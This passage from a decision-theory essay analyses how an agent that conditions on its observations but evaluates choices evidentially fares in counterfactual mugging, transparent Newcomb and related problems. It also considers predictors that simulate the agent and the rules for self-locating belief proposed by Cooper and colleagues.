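The fully updateless agent always pays and ends with $9,900. When the hybrid hears that the coin landed heads, it rules out the tails world and takes its response to tails as given. If *t* is the probability that Omega predicted it would pay on tails, paying is worth $10,000*t* − $100 and refusing is worth $10,000*t*, so refusing is $100 better whatever *t* is. The same calculation applies on tails, so the hybrid refuses both times, Omega predicts this, and the hybrid gets nothing.

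The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the players are the agent that hears heads and the agent that hears tails. Each can pay $100 to give the other $10,000, although only one of them ever exists.

Leong's newer version lowers the payment to $1 and raises the stakes to $1 million of damage, which Omega inflicts if it predicted that the agent would have refused on the other result. Omega tosses the coin, writes down its prediction about the other result and seals it in an envelope. It then explains everything, asks for the dollar, and opens the envelope only after the agent has decided. The hybrid keeps its dollar and suffers the damage whichever way the coin lands.

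Leong argues against the idea that, after making an observation, an agent should stop caring about worlds where the observation went differently. One commenter defended that idea, arguing that the agent who saw the other result does not exist and so does not matter. Another replied that the prediction about that agent does exist in the actual world, and that anyone who knows they would refuse should expect the damage.

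Another commenter noticed that replacing the prize with a threat complicates the problem. Some people think an agent should refuse threats on principle, because giving in encourages more of them. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, that refusing cannot deter Omega, and that Omega will never do anything like this again. The earlier version with the $10,000 prize avoids the issue.

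### When the agent knows it would act alike

The hybrid gets nothing because it treats its responses to heads and tails as independent. An agent may have good reason to think they are correlated, since it runs a single procedure and heads and tails play identical roles in the game. Whatever leads it to pay on heads would probably have led it to pay on tails too.

After heads, paying is evidence that Omega predicted the agent would pay on tails, and Omega pays out the $10,000 in the heads world. If the agent is certain it would act the same way on heads and tails, it values paying at $9,900 and refusing at $0. It therefore pays even if it has ruled out the tails world and doesn't care about anyone in it.

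Paying is worthwhile even if it only slightly raises the probability that the agent would also have paid on the other result. The increase must exceed one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is the $100 that the agent pays. In Leong's newer version, the increase only needs to exceed one in a million.

The hybrid cannot reason this way, because it chooses only for copies with the same observation, and hearing heads is a different observation from hearing tails. A redesigned version could take account of links between different observations, but that would cause problems in other cases. Assuming such a link earns $9,900 here, but in Conitzer's Dutch book Beauty loses money because she assumes that her choice in a white room will match her choice in a black one.

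The redesigned hybrid would still refuse to pay in Nesov's problem. Omega pays nothing after tails, whatever it predicted, so no link between choices could get the agent the $10,000 in the tails world.

One can resist this reply by making the game asymmetric. Suppose Omega still asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. Paying $100 no longer guarantees that the agent would have paid $200, so the agent cannot appeal to symmetry alone. An agent that always pays still does much better than one that never pays, netting $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails.

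This small change does little to block the reply, because both requests are tiny compared with the prize. An agent that pays $100 because it expects its choices to match could easily pay $200 for the same reason. On tails, the link between its choices now has to be worth two percentage points instead of one. Similarly, Armstrong's two Beauties can rely on each other at most prices even though they value the coupon slightly differently.

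Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads but $9,000 on tails. Paying on tails is then worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the agent would have paid on heads by more than 90 percentage points. An agent that thinks the link is weaker will refuse. If it can foresee this refusal when the coin lands heads, it has no reason to pay the $100 either, so it gets nothing on either result. An agent that always paid would get $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails. To be sure of getting these amounts, an agent has to choose its two responses together.

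### What the symmetric version adds to the case for paying

In the symmetric version, the hybrid disregards worlds already ruled out and treats its responses to different observations as independent, which costs it $9,900 however the coin lands. This is a counterexample to an argument that someone who refuses to pay Omega might make, that disregarding those worlds can never leave an agent poorer in the world it actually inhabits.

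An agent can consistently pay in the symmetric version, because its choices are linked, and refuse in Nesov's problem, because no link could help. In Nesov's problem, refusing leaves the agent better off in one world and worse off in the other. To argue from paying in the symmetric version to paying in Nesov's problem, a defender of paying needs a further premise, such as that an agent should keep following the best policy even when all the benefits fall in worlds it has ruled out.

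A side bet can make refusing worse in both worlds of Nesov's problem too. Suppose the agent can bet on the coin at even odds before Omega tosses it. An agent that will pay Omega can stake $5,050 on tails. On heads it loses the stake but receives $10,000, and on tails it wins $5,050 and hands over $100, so it gains $4,950 either way. An agent that will refuse can't guarantee itself more than zero with any even-odds bet. But the agent has to know about the game in advance to place the bet, and Nesov's agent hears about it only after the toss. The only argument left for paying is that the policy had an expected value of $4,950 before the coin landed.

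## What the agent does in transparent Newcomb

The hybrid refuses to pay Omega because the prize lies in a world it has ruled out. In transparent Newcomb, it can see the prize, but its way of choosing still costs it nearly a million dollars on average. This again assumes the predictor does not run a copy of the agent.

### When the large box is full

In one version, the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that finds the large box empty has no reason to leave the $1,000, so the only open question is what it does when the box is full.

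Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whatever the agent's policy. An agent that would leave the thousand finds a full box with probability *q* and wins $1,000,000. Otherwise it finds an empty box and takes the $1,000. An agent that would take both finds a full box only when the predictor errs. It then wins $1,001,000, and the rest of the time it wins $1,000. Leaving the thousand is the better policy when

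1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) > 1,001,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*.

The fully updateless agent leaves the thousand if the predictor's accuracy, *q*, is above about 50.03%, because leaving it then has a higher ex ante value than taking both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the ex ante value is $990,010 for leaving the thousand and $11,000 for taking both.

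The hybrid goes through its four steps.

1. In one world the large box is full, and in the other it is empty. Both have some prior probability.
2. The agent sees a full box and crosses out the world with the empty one.
3. The remaining world contains one copy of the agent. Its total payoff is $1,001,000 if it takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if it takes only the large one.
4. The hybrid takes both.

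The predictor's accuracy does not affect this comparison, so the hybrid takes both boxes however reliable the predictor is, as long as the predictor can err. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the hybrid wins only $11,000 on average. For the same reason, the hybrid would refuse to pay Parfit's driver after reaching the city.

The hybrid does much better if it can't see inside the large box. In Newcomb's original problem, it takes only the opaque box and wins $990,000 on average. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to have the large box be opaque instead of transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that followers of evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold, since information should not make a rational agent expect to do worse.

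The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both boxes, because someone facing two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more that way. He calls people who leave the $1,000 irrational, though he accepts that nearly all of them end up with $1 million, while most people who take both boxes end up with $1,000.

### If the predictor never errs

To compare its options, the hybrid has to know what it would win if it saw a full box and took both. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both never sees a full box. Seeing a full box and taking both therefore has probability zero, so an evidential reasoner calculating its value would have to divide zero by zero.

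Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for evidential decision theory leaves out any action with probability zero. Under that convention, the hybrid leaves the thousand and gets the million, but only because it has no other action to consider. The convention can just as easily produce bad choices. For example, an evidential agent that is certain it will pick up a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill cannot consider taking the $100.

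*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* discusses the same difficulty in the story of Parfit's driver. Asking what a person who never pays would do in the city leads to a contradiction, because a driver who predicts perfectly would never have brought that person there. But suppose the driver picks a random number from 1 to 10,000, offers everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Then even if the number is 120, one can imagine that it had been 1 and the person had reached the city.

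The same repair works in transparent Newcomb. If the predictor errs one time in a million, a few agents that would take both boxes find a full box and win $1,001,000. The hybrid's comparison is the same for every error rate above zero and undefined only at zero. But the post warns that an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one.

Its own solution is to ask how the agent would respond to an *input* describing the situation, even if the agent could never be in that situation. A program that always refuses to pay can still receive the input "you are in the city" and return an answer. The predictor therefore has a well-defined question about every agent. This doesn't determine how much the hybrid would win by taking both boxes, because that depends on what the large box contains when the agent sees it full.

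The hybrid's choice also depends on which kind of error is allowed. Suppose the predictor never errs, but the agent occasionally mistakes an empty box for a full one. If the agent seems to see a full box and takes both boxes, the large one must really be empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. If it takes only the large box, it gets the million. The hybrid would therefore take only the large box.

When both the predictor and the agent's eyesight can be wrong, the hybrid takes both boxes only if it trusts its eyesight far more than it trusts the predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the hybrid's chance of mistaking an empty box for a full one must be below about 1 in 100,000. Otherwise, taking both boxes is strong enough evidence that the box is empty to outweigh the extra $1,000. From here on, we assume that the agent always sees the boxes correctly.

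### When the large box is empty

In another version, the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box *empty*. An agent that finds the large box full can now take both boxes without having lowered the chance that it would be filled, so the open question is what the agent does when the large box is empty.

| Response the predictor checks | Policy | Payoff if the predictor is right | Payoff if it is wrong | Ex ante value at 99% accuracy |
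|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a full box | Leave the thousand | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| To a full box | Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| To an empty box | Leave the thousand | $1,001,000 | $0 | $990,990 |
| To an empty box | Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Once the hybrid sees an empty box, it compares $1,000 with nothing and takes the $1,000. A fully updateless agent would leave with nothing in the same situation, because its policy makes that situation very unlikely.

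This version resembles counterfactual mugging much more closely, because an agent that leaves the thousand in front of an empty box gets nothing, and only an agent that saw a full box benefits from the policy. The resemblance is closer still if counterfactual mugging is changed to have no coin. Omega then gives $1,000 to any agent that it predicts would hand over $100 if asked, and asks every other agent for $100. Being asked corresponds to seeing the empty box, and paying corresponds to leaving the thousand.

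The game without a coin still differs in an important way from Nesov's game, where an agent that would pay has to do so half the time. Without the coin, such an agent hardly ever has to pay, because Omega asks it only by mistake.

### How the two failures differ

A policy can affect an agent's expected winnings by changing how likely the observation is, what the agent wins if it makes that observation, or what it wins if it doesn't. The next table shows how these change when an agent switches from keeping the money to giving it up, assuming a perfect Omega and a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

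| Problem and observation | Chance of the observation | Payoff after it | Payoff otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | 50% → 50% | $0 → −$100 | $0 → $10,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box (response to it checked) | 1% → 99% | $1,001,000 → $1,000,000 | $1,000 → $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, empty box (response to it checked) | 99% → 1% | $1,000 → $0 | $1,001,000 → $1,001,000 |

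The hybrid considers only the payoff after the observation, and that payoff falls in every row. In counterfactual mugging, it overlooks how its policy changes what it would win on heads, though the coin is fair whether or not it would pay. In transparent Newcomb, it overlooks how its policy changes the odds of seeing a full box. Its winnings after the other observation stay the same.

The theorem showing that the hybrid follows the best plan assumes that neither kind of change occurs. A commenter under *EDT with updating double counts* makes the related point that ruling out worlds where the agent does not exist is a form of updating that doesn't change its behaviour in normal situations. Counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb are abnormal in different ways, so fixing the hybrid's behaviour in one may not fix it in the other.

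### Conditioning when the choice affects the observation

Among agents that would leave the $1,000, about 99 in 100 see a full box, compared with about one in 100 among agents that would take both boxes. The hybrid ignores this difference and compares only the winnings of agents that see a full box, which are $1,000,000 for those that leave the $1,000 and $1,001,000 for those that take both.

The omission comes from dividing by P(*o*), the probability of the observation. The division is harmless when P(*o*) is the same for every action, but here it is 0.99 for an agent that leaves the thousand and 0.01 for one that takes both. Without the division, leaving the thousand scores 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both scores 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $10,010, so the agent would leave the thousand.

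This amounts to giving every world without the observation a value of zero, so the choice depends on where zero is set. Suppose the agent starts out $2,000,000 in debt and counts its final wealth instead of its winnings. Leaving the thousand scores 0.99 × −$1,000,000, or −$990,000, while taking both scores 0.01 × −$999,000, or −$9,990. The agent therefore takes both, even though the debt doesn't affect which policy earns more.

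Another possible repair is to rule out a world only if none of the available actions would lead to the observation there. Suppose the predictor is right in one world and wrong in the other. Leaving the thousand leads to a full box in the first world, and taking both boxes leads to one in the second, so the agent rules out neither world. It then compares $990,010 with $11,000 and leaves the thousand. It would still refuse to pay Omega, because none of its actions could make Omega ask for money if the coin landed heads. But the repair seems arbitrary, since adding an option that the agent would never choose could bring back a world it had ruled out.

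A thought experiment from LessWrong suggests that conditioning can cause worse problems than losing money when an agent's choice affects its observations. Someone wakes in 2100, after humanity has either flourished or died out, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Omega may offer this person a button that does nothing except hurt whoever presses it. Omega makes the offer only if humanity flourished and it predicted that the person would press the button, or if humanity died out and it predicted that the person would refuse.

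Suppose a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000,000 units, the pain subtracts 1 unit, and Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time. After receiving the offer, an agent that reasons evidentially treats pressing as evidence that humanity flourished. It values pressing at 989,999 and refusing at 10,000, so it presses. But humanity's prior chance of flourishing is 1/2 under either policy, and pressing affects only which kind of world the offer arrives in. Judged from the prior, the policy of pressing is worth 499,999.5, slightly less than the 500,000 for refusing.

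The hybrid would press too. It would do so even without dividing by P(*o*), because the chance of receiving the offer is 1/2 under either policy. The argument's conclusion is that agents should give up conditioning and choose policies from the prior. In counterfactual mugging, refusing at least saves $100, whereas here the agent hurts itself and gains nothing.

That conclusion is too broad, because the problem comes from combining conditioning with evidential evaluation. An agent that conditions on the offer but evaluates causally takes humanity's fate as given and refuses to press the button. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 from a homeowner who fears a costly termite infestation. The blackmailer sends the letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential reasoner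 pays, while a causal one refuses. The button case is therefore an objection only to the combination, and a defender of conditioning can reply by giving up evidential evaluation.

### Choosing a whole policy

The hybrid chooses one action at a time, but choosing a whole policy would not make it leave the thousand if it still first conditioned on what it saw. Suppose it sees a full box, rules out the world with an empty one, and then compares policies. Every policy of taking both from a full box is worth $1,001,000, and every policy of leaving the thousand in that case is worth $1,000,000, so the agent picks a policy of taking both. Its planned response to an empty box doesn't affect these values, because it has already ruled that case out.

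For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" as a name for what distinguishes agents that leave the thousand.

Conversely, an agent that does not condition can leave the thousand without choosing a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that chooses only its response to a full box and is unsure whether it would take both boxes if it saw an empty one. Let *r* be the probability that it would. Leaving the thousand is worth $990,000 + $10*r*, and taking both is worth $10,010 + $990*r*. Leaving the thousand is better for every *r*, so the agent does not need to decide first what it would do if the box were empty.

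### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of problem in which updateless reasoning does better. In *all-upside* cases, the agent itself expects to win more, even at the moment of decision. In *mixed-upside* cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, so whether the gains justify the agent's loss depends on the prior.

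A commenter objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. In the commenter's view, counterfactual mugging is different because the agent asked for money exists whatever it does, while in all-upside cases an agent can prevent the world it is in from existing by choosing differently. Demski agreed and added that all-upside choices are good no matter how the probabilities shift, whereas mixed-upside choices are a gamble.

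With a perfect predictor, transparent Newcomb is an all-upside case in this second sense. An agent that leaves the $1,000 always wins $1,000,000, and one that takes both always wins $1,000, so no prior makes taking both the better policy. Counterfactual mugging is a gamble even when Omega predicts perfectly, because an agent that would pay loses $100 if the coin lands tails.

Transparent Newcomb also becomes a gamble once the predictor can err. If the predictor is wrong, an agent that leaves the thousand wins $1,000 and one that takes both wins $1,001,000. The possibility of error that made the hybrid's comparison well defined therefore also makes this a mixed-upside case. At 99% accuracy, leaving the thousand is still a very favourable gamble, and it remains favourable for anyone who thinks the predictor is even slightly better than a coin toss.

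Demski's original description, in which the agent gains at the moment of decision, fits less well. An agent looking at a full box would get $1,000 more by taking both. In the version that checks the response to an empty box, leaving the $1,000 is an all-upside policy if the predictor is perfect, but any agent that carried it out in front of an empty box would get nothing. "Always wins more" therefore describes the policy more accurately than it describes the agent making the decision.

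The distinction helps explain how a theory can handle transparent Newcomb but not counterfactual mugging. Demski notes that a decision theory can succeed in all-upside cases but fail in mixed-upside ones, and thinks that no natural theory would do the reverse. For example, an agent that follows timeless decision theory refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging but can leave the thousand in transparent Newcomb.

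### What would happen "if I took both"

The hybrid assumes that the large box would still be full if it took both. A timeless agent can condition on seeing a full box and still reject that assumption, because it treats the prediction as depending on the output of its own computation. If that computation had returned "take both", the predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only the large box.

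The agent can reason this way without doubting what it sees. Someone who has just switched on a lamp can see that it is lit and still conclude that the room would be dark if they had not touched the switch. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory* extends causal diagrams to include abstract computations and treats the agent's decision as the output of one. A change in that output can then change the prediction, much as the switch changes the lamp. Omega's coin does not depend on the agent's computation, so it would have landed tails whatever the agent decided.

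The hybrid, as defined here, takes both boxes when it sees that the large one is full. It keeps the observed contents of the box fixed when it imagines taking both, so it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. MacDermott and colleagues reach the same verdict for "updateful FDT", a close relative of the hybrid that also keeps the observed contents fixed.

The timeless verdict is also less secure when the predictor can err. Suppose the agent asks what would have happened if it had chosen differently, holding fixed whether the predictor was right about it. If it expects to leave the thousand, it can infer from a full box that the predictor was right, so taking both would have meant an empty box. If it is sure that it will take both, a full box means that the predictor was wrong. A predictor that was wrong about an agent leaving the thousand would have left the box empty, so taking both now looks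 better by $1,000,000.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, such an agent leaves the thousand unless it starts out about 99% sure that it will take both boxes. Most agents would not start out that sure, but one that did would have no reason to change its expectation.

The same reasoning gives no stable answer in the version where the predictor checks how the agent responds to an empty box, because the agent has a reason to do the opposite of whatever it expects to do. If it expects to take the $1,000, it can infer from the empty box that the predictor was right, so leaving the $1,000 would have filled the large box. If it expects to leave the $1,000, the predictor must have been wrong, so taking the $1,000 would have filled the large box.

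## How to check whether the predictor runs a copy of the agent

So far, the predictor has worked out what the hybrid would do without running a copy of it. If the predictor does run a copy, and gives it the same observation as the real agent, the hybrid makes the opposite choice in both problems. It pays Omega in counterfactual mugging and leaves the thousand dollars in the box in transparent Newcomb.

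Some writers think a reliable predictor would have to run a copy of the agent. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers a predictor for Newcomb's problem that sorts people into categories, using anything from church membership to bowling scores, and looks up how each category has chosen before. He imagines that this might be right 80% of the time. He argues that to be right 9,999 times in 10,000, the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because a choice can depend on whether a memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls predicting your choices "you-complete", meaning that anything able to do it reliably must contain another copy of you.

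If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the agent might be that copy. Aaronson discussed Newcomb's problem along these lines in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), as did Neal in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The idea appeals to people who judge acts by what they cause because, as *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* points out, the simulation runs before the predictor decides, so a simulated agent's choice influences the prediction without backwards causation. A simulation matters to the hybrid because it can put someone with the agent's observation into a world that the agent would otherwise rule out.

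### Counterfactual mugging with a simulation

Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega runs a simulated copy of the agent, tells the copy that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. If the copy pays, Omega gives the real agent $10,000. When the coin lands tails, Omega asks the real agent for $100, as before.

The simulated agent on heads now hears exactly what the real agent hears on tails. Both worlds contain the observation, so the hybrid rules out neither. Paying gains $10,000 in the heads world and loses $100 in the tails world, for an expected value of $4,950. The hybrid therefore pays, for the same reason the fully updateless agent does.

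The agent also pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma if Omega predicts by simulating it. An agent that hears "heads" might be a simulation that Omega is running after tails, and one that hears "tails" might be a simulation that Omega is running after heads. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 in expectation after either report, and an agent that pays after both ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands.

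These calculations assume that the simulated agent cares about the real one. The simulated agent never receives any money, and the real agent that collects the $10,000 is not strictly a copy of it, because the real agent has not heard that the coin landed tails. A hybrid that counted only the money of instances that share its observation would gain nothing on heads and lose $100 on tails by paying, so it would refuse to pay.

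Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulated person not to care about the real one, since their thoughts are nearly identical and neither can tell which of them is real. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who defined "me" that narrowly would have no reason to care about their own future. A critic could answer that the real agent doesn't grow out of its simulation the way your future self grows out of your present one.

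The hybrid can pay without being sure that Omega runs simulations. Let *s* be the probability that Omega uses a simulation and 1 − *s* the probability that it predicts perfectly in some other way. The hybrid rules out only the heads worlds without a simulation, so it pays if 10,000*s* is more than 100, which means *s* must be above 1%.

### Transparent Newcomb with a simulation

Suppose the predictor shows a simulated agent a full box, and fills the real box if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000. Every world then contains someone who sees a full box, whatever the agent's policy. If the hybrid would leave the $1,000, the real agent finds a full box and gets $1,000,000. If it would take both, the real agent finds an empty box and gets only the $1,000. A hybrid that cares about the real payout therefore leaves the $1,000.

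If the predictor acts on the opposite of the simulation's result 1% of the time, the hybrid assigns $990,010 to leaving the thousand and $11,000 to taking both, which are the ex ante values. The hybrid went wrong without a simulation because its policy changed the chance of seeing a full box, but a simulation makes that chance 100% under either policy.

The same reasoning applies when the predictor checks the response to an empty box. The simulated agent sees an empty box, and the hybrid compares $1,001,000 for leaving the thousand with $1,000 for taking it, so it leaves the thousand. The real agent then finds a full box and takes both boxes.

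If the predictor runs a simulation, the hybrid can also calculate the value of taking both boxes when the predictor never errs. This follows from an argument on LessWrong about an agent that suspects it may be in the predictor's simulation. A simulated agent can see a full box and take both, so seeing a full box no longer proves that the real one is full. By the same argument, if doubt about being simulated is legitimate here, it is also legitimate in counterfactual mugging, so an agent could reach many of the updateless answers while still conditioning on what it observes. This holds only where the predictor might really have produced the observation in a simulation.

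In transparent Newcomb, even a very small chance that the predictor runs a copy of the agent is enough to make the hybrid leave the thousand. Suppose the predictor uses a perfect simulation with probability *s*, and otherwise uses a copy-free method that is right 99% of the time. The hybrid leaves the thousand if *s* is above about 1 in 100,000. An agent that takes both boxes would rarely see a full box outside a simulation, so taking both is strong evidence that the real box is empty.

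An agent that didn't care about the real payout might also leave the thousand, because leaving it is evidence that the agent is real and about to collect the million. This reason appeals only to an agent that would rather be real and rich than simulated.

Neal analyses the original opaque-box problem for someone who thinks they are equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking only the opaque box causes them to gain $1,000,000 if they are simulated and lose $1,000 if they are real, so a causal reasoner expects to gain $499,500. An evidential reasoner expects to gain $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, because the choice is also evidence of what the other instance does. Neal concludes that the appeal of taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect is no reason to prefer evidential to causal evaluation.

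Instances that follow the same policy can still act differently. In another of Neal's examples, the predictor runs three simulations and predicts what the majority do, and each instance can randomize independently. The best policy is to take only the opaque box about 99.98% of the time and both boxes otherwise. The real agent occasionally gets an extra $1,000, and the opaque box is almost always full because two simulations hardly ever take both boxes in the same game. This policy earns only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but the hybrid would choose it because it scores each probability as if every instance used that probability.

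### When the number of copies matters

With a prize of $10,000, an agent that weights worlds by copies also pays Omega. A smaller prize distinguishes this agent from the hybrid. Suppose the prize is $150, the cost is still $100, and Omega runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands but uses the result only on heads. The heads world then contains one instance that hears "tails", and the tails world contains two, one simulated and one real.

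The policy of paying has an ex ante value of $25 (half of $150 minus half of $100). The next table compares the value each agent puts on paying and the prize above which it would pay.

| Agent | Value of paying for a $150 prize | Pays if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, does not weight by copies (the hybrid) | $25 | $100 |
| Evidential, weights worlds by copies | −$16.67 | $200 |
| Causal, weights worlds by copies | $16.67 | $100 |
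| Causal, does not weight by copies | $50 | $50 |

The evidential agent that weights by copies gives tails a probability of 2/3, because two of the three instances occur under tails. It also counts the full $100 loss for each of those two instances, since paying now is evidence that the real agent pays. It therefore values paying at 1/3 × $150 − 2/3 × $100, which is negative, so it refuses a bet that is favourable ex ante.

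The causal agent with the same weights considers three equally likely positions. Paying earns $150 if the agent is the simulation on heads, changes nothing if it is the simulation on tails, and costs $100 if it is the real agent. Paying therefore gains $16.67 on average, so the agent pays. The causal agent that does not weight by copies gives the real agent's position a probability of only 1/4, so it underweights the $100 cost. It would pay even if the prize were only $60, although that policy loses $20 on average.

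Extra simulations on heads have the opposite effect on the evidential agent that weights by copies. If Omega runs two simulations on heads and none on tails, this agent gives heads a probability of 2/3 and also pays when the prize is $60. The hybrid makes the same choice however many simulations Omega runs, as long as at least one simulation on heads is told "tails".

The hybrid only needs to know whether a world contains anyone with its observation, so it doesn't have to count copies. An agent that weights worlds by copies has to count them before it can decide about the $150, which can be difficult. Neal asks whether running a program and its duplicate on two computers creates two conscious beings or one, and what to say about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors.

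### What simulations can reproduce

Some predictors behave as if they ran copies of the agent even though they don't. Cooper and colleagues study when this happens, and whether a causal agent could follow the best ex ante policy by suspecting that it is one of the simulations. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*, and a *dependence function* describes how its behaviour varies with that policy.

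Their simplest case is a predictor that fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes two. This predictor could be tossing a fair coin. On heads, it would fill the box with probability 0.5. On tails, it would simulate the agent and fill the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every policy.

In general, an exact model of this kind samples a fixed number of actions from the agent's policy and responds to them according to a rule. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a model exists exactly when the dependence function is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions that can be written without negative coefficients. Each term stands for the chance of drawing certain actions, and its coefficient reflects the chance of responding to them in a certain way, which cannot be negative.

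Some simple polynomials fail this test. Suppose a dependant acts with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of acting. The dependant never acts if the agent's action is certain, and always acts if the agent tosses a fair coin. Simulations can't reproduce this, because simulations of an agent tossing a fair coin sometimes all produce the same action, and the dependant would then fail to act, just as it would if the agent's action were certain.

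When an exact model is impossible, an approximate one may be enough. One of the paper's examples involves a square root, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce exactly. If the dependence function is continuous, so that small changes in policy never produce sudden jumps, a model with enough simulations can approximate it to any desired accuracy. The best policies in the approximate problems also approach the best policies in the original.

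The paper's new rule, *generalised generalised thirding*, extends the practice of weighting by copies and needs no simulations. The agent gives a dependant a larger share of its credence the more often the dependant is expected to act and the more strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The agent also allows for the dependant to respond differently from how the agent itself acts. The rule applies whenever the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere.

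Under this rule, a causal agent that expects to follow the best ex ante policy has no reason to depart from it, but it may not find that policy. In one example, Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin Theodora, who faces the same choice twice because a drug makes her forget the first time. Each time, Theodora behaves as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually followed the majority. Dorothea does best by staying silent about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 to her. But she would also have no reason to depart from staying silent 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available and is worth about 1.68.

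### Where causal agents cannot be helped

The whole approach fails when the predictor's action depends discontinuously on the agent's probability of acting. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any nonzero chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1, poisoned wine is worth −100, and leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

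A causal agent that expects to follow this policy will want to abandon it. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, and drinking gains 1. If it is somehow the demon's prediction, "drinking" poisons the wine, but this does no harm because the real agent will not drink. Drinking therefore looks better as long as the agent gives some credence to being the real one.

The proof covers every rule for self-locating beliefs that meets two conditions. The agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and think that its choice makes a difference to what that copy does. It must also give no credence to situations that its own policy makes impossible. Any sensible rule seems to meet both conditions.

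The hybrid does not drink the wine, because it evaluates choices evidentially and so treats any chance of drinking as a sign that the wine is poisoned. The theorem limits how far self-locating beliefs can repair causal evaluation, which gives a defender of the hybrid a reason to keep its evidential half.

Causal agents also choose badly when instances cannot randomize independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box a simulated copy did not take. If the copy took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. If the two instances always make the same choice, any box the agent pays for is empty, so it should take neither. A causal agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding the $3, so it wants to buy one. The hybrid takes neither, because it supposes that its copy makes the same choice it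 does.

### Exact copies and things that decide alike

These results don't show that the hybrid pays Omega whenever the prediction depends smoothly enough on its policy. Cooper and colleagues' main setting leaves out what each dependant observes, so it doesn't distinguish an exact copy, which has the same observation as the agent, from something that merely makes the same decisions.

An appendix adds observations, but lets an agent give credence to being something that has not made the same observations. With Omega, an agent that hears "tails" could give half its credence to being the prediction Omega makes on heads, because that prediction depends on how the agent responds to "tails". A causal agent with these beliefs values paying at $4,950, even if nobody in the heads world hears that the coin landed tails, but the hybrid's second step would rule out the heads world.

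The authors made this choice partly because an agent can miss the best policy if it refuses to identify with a twin who reasons the same way but has slightly different observations, such as seeing different-coloured shoes on their own feet. They also suggest that whether an agent should identify with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. On this view, the agent should treat an accurate prediction as a copy, because the prediction always matches the agent's choice.

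If the hybrid adopted this proposal, it would pay Omega even if Omega ran no simulation. But it would then keep every world in which something depends on its response to what it has observed, as Dai's updateless procedure does. The hybrid would still choose one response at a time, but it would no longer ignore worlds that its evidence excludes, and ignoring them was the reason for having a hybrid.

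A predictor can also be accurate without containing anything like the agent. If a program runs a long, complicated loop, discards the result, and returns 42, a programmer can predict the output by reading only the last line. The usual reply is that a decision about Newcomb's problem draws on so much of a person's thinking that an accurate model would have to include most of it. That is plausible for people, but less so for the hybrid. When nothing in the heads world hears "tails", one line of algebra proves that the hybrid refuses to pay, whatever the prize, so a predictor can know this without imagining a particular agent hearing a particular request.

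Even a detailed simulation might not count as a copy of the agent. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind is conscious. If it were not, he says, you could tell that you were not the simulation, and you should treat the predictor like one that uses categories. He also notes that quantum physics rules out a perfect duplicate of a person, although a rougher one might be good enough. An artificial intelligence on a digital computer would be easy to duplicate.

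### Must the simulation deceive its subject?

If the coin lands heads, Omega falsely tells the simulated agent that it landed tails. In Nesov's version, Omega never lies. If that rule covers simulated agents, anyone who hears "tails" can be sure it did land tails, and the hybrid refuses after all. Neal raises a similar worry about Newcomb's problem. Participants are supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but someone who might be simulated does not know this.

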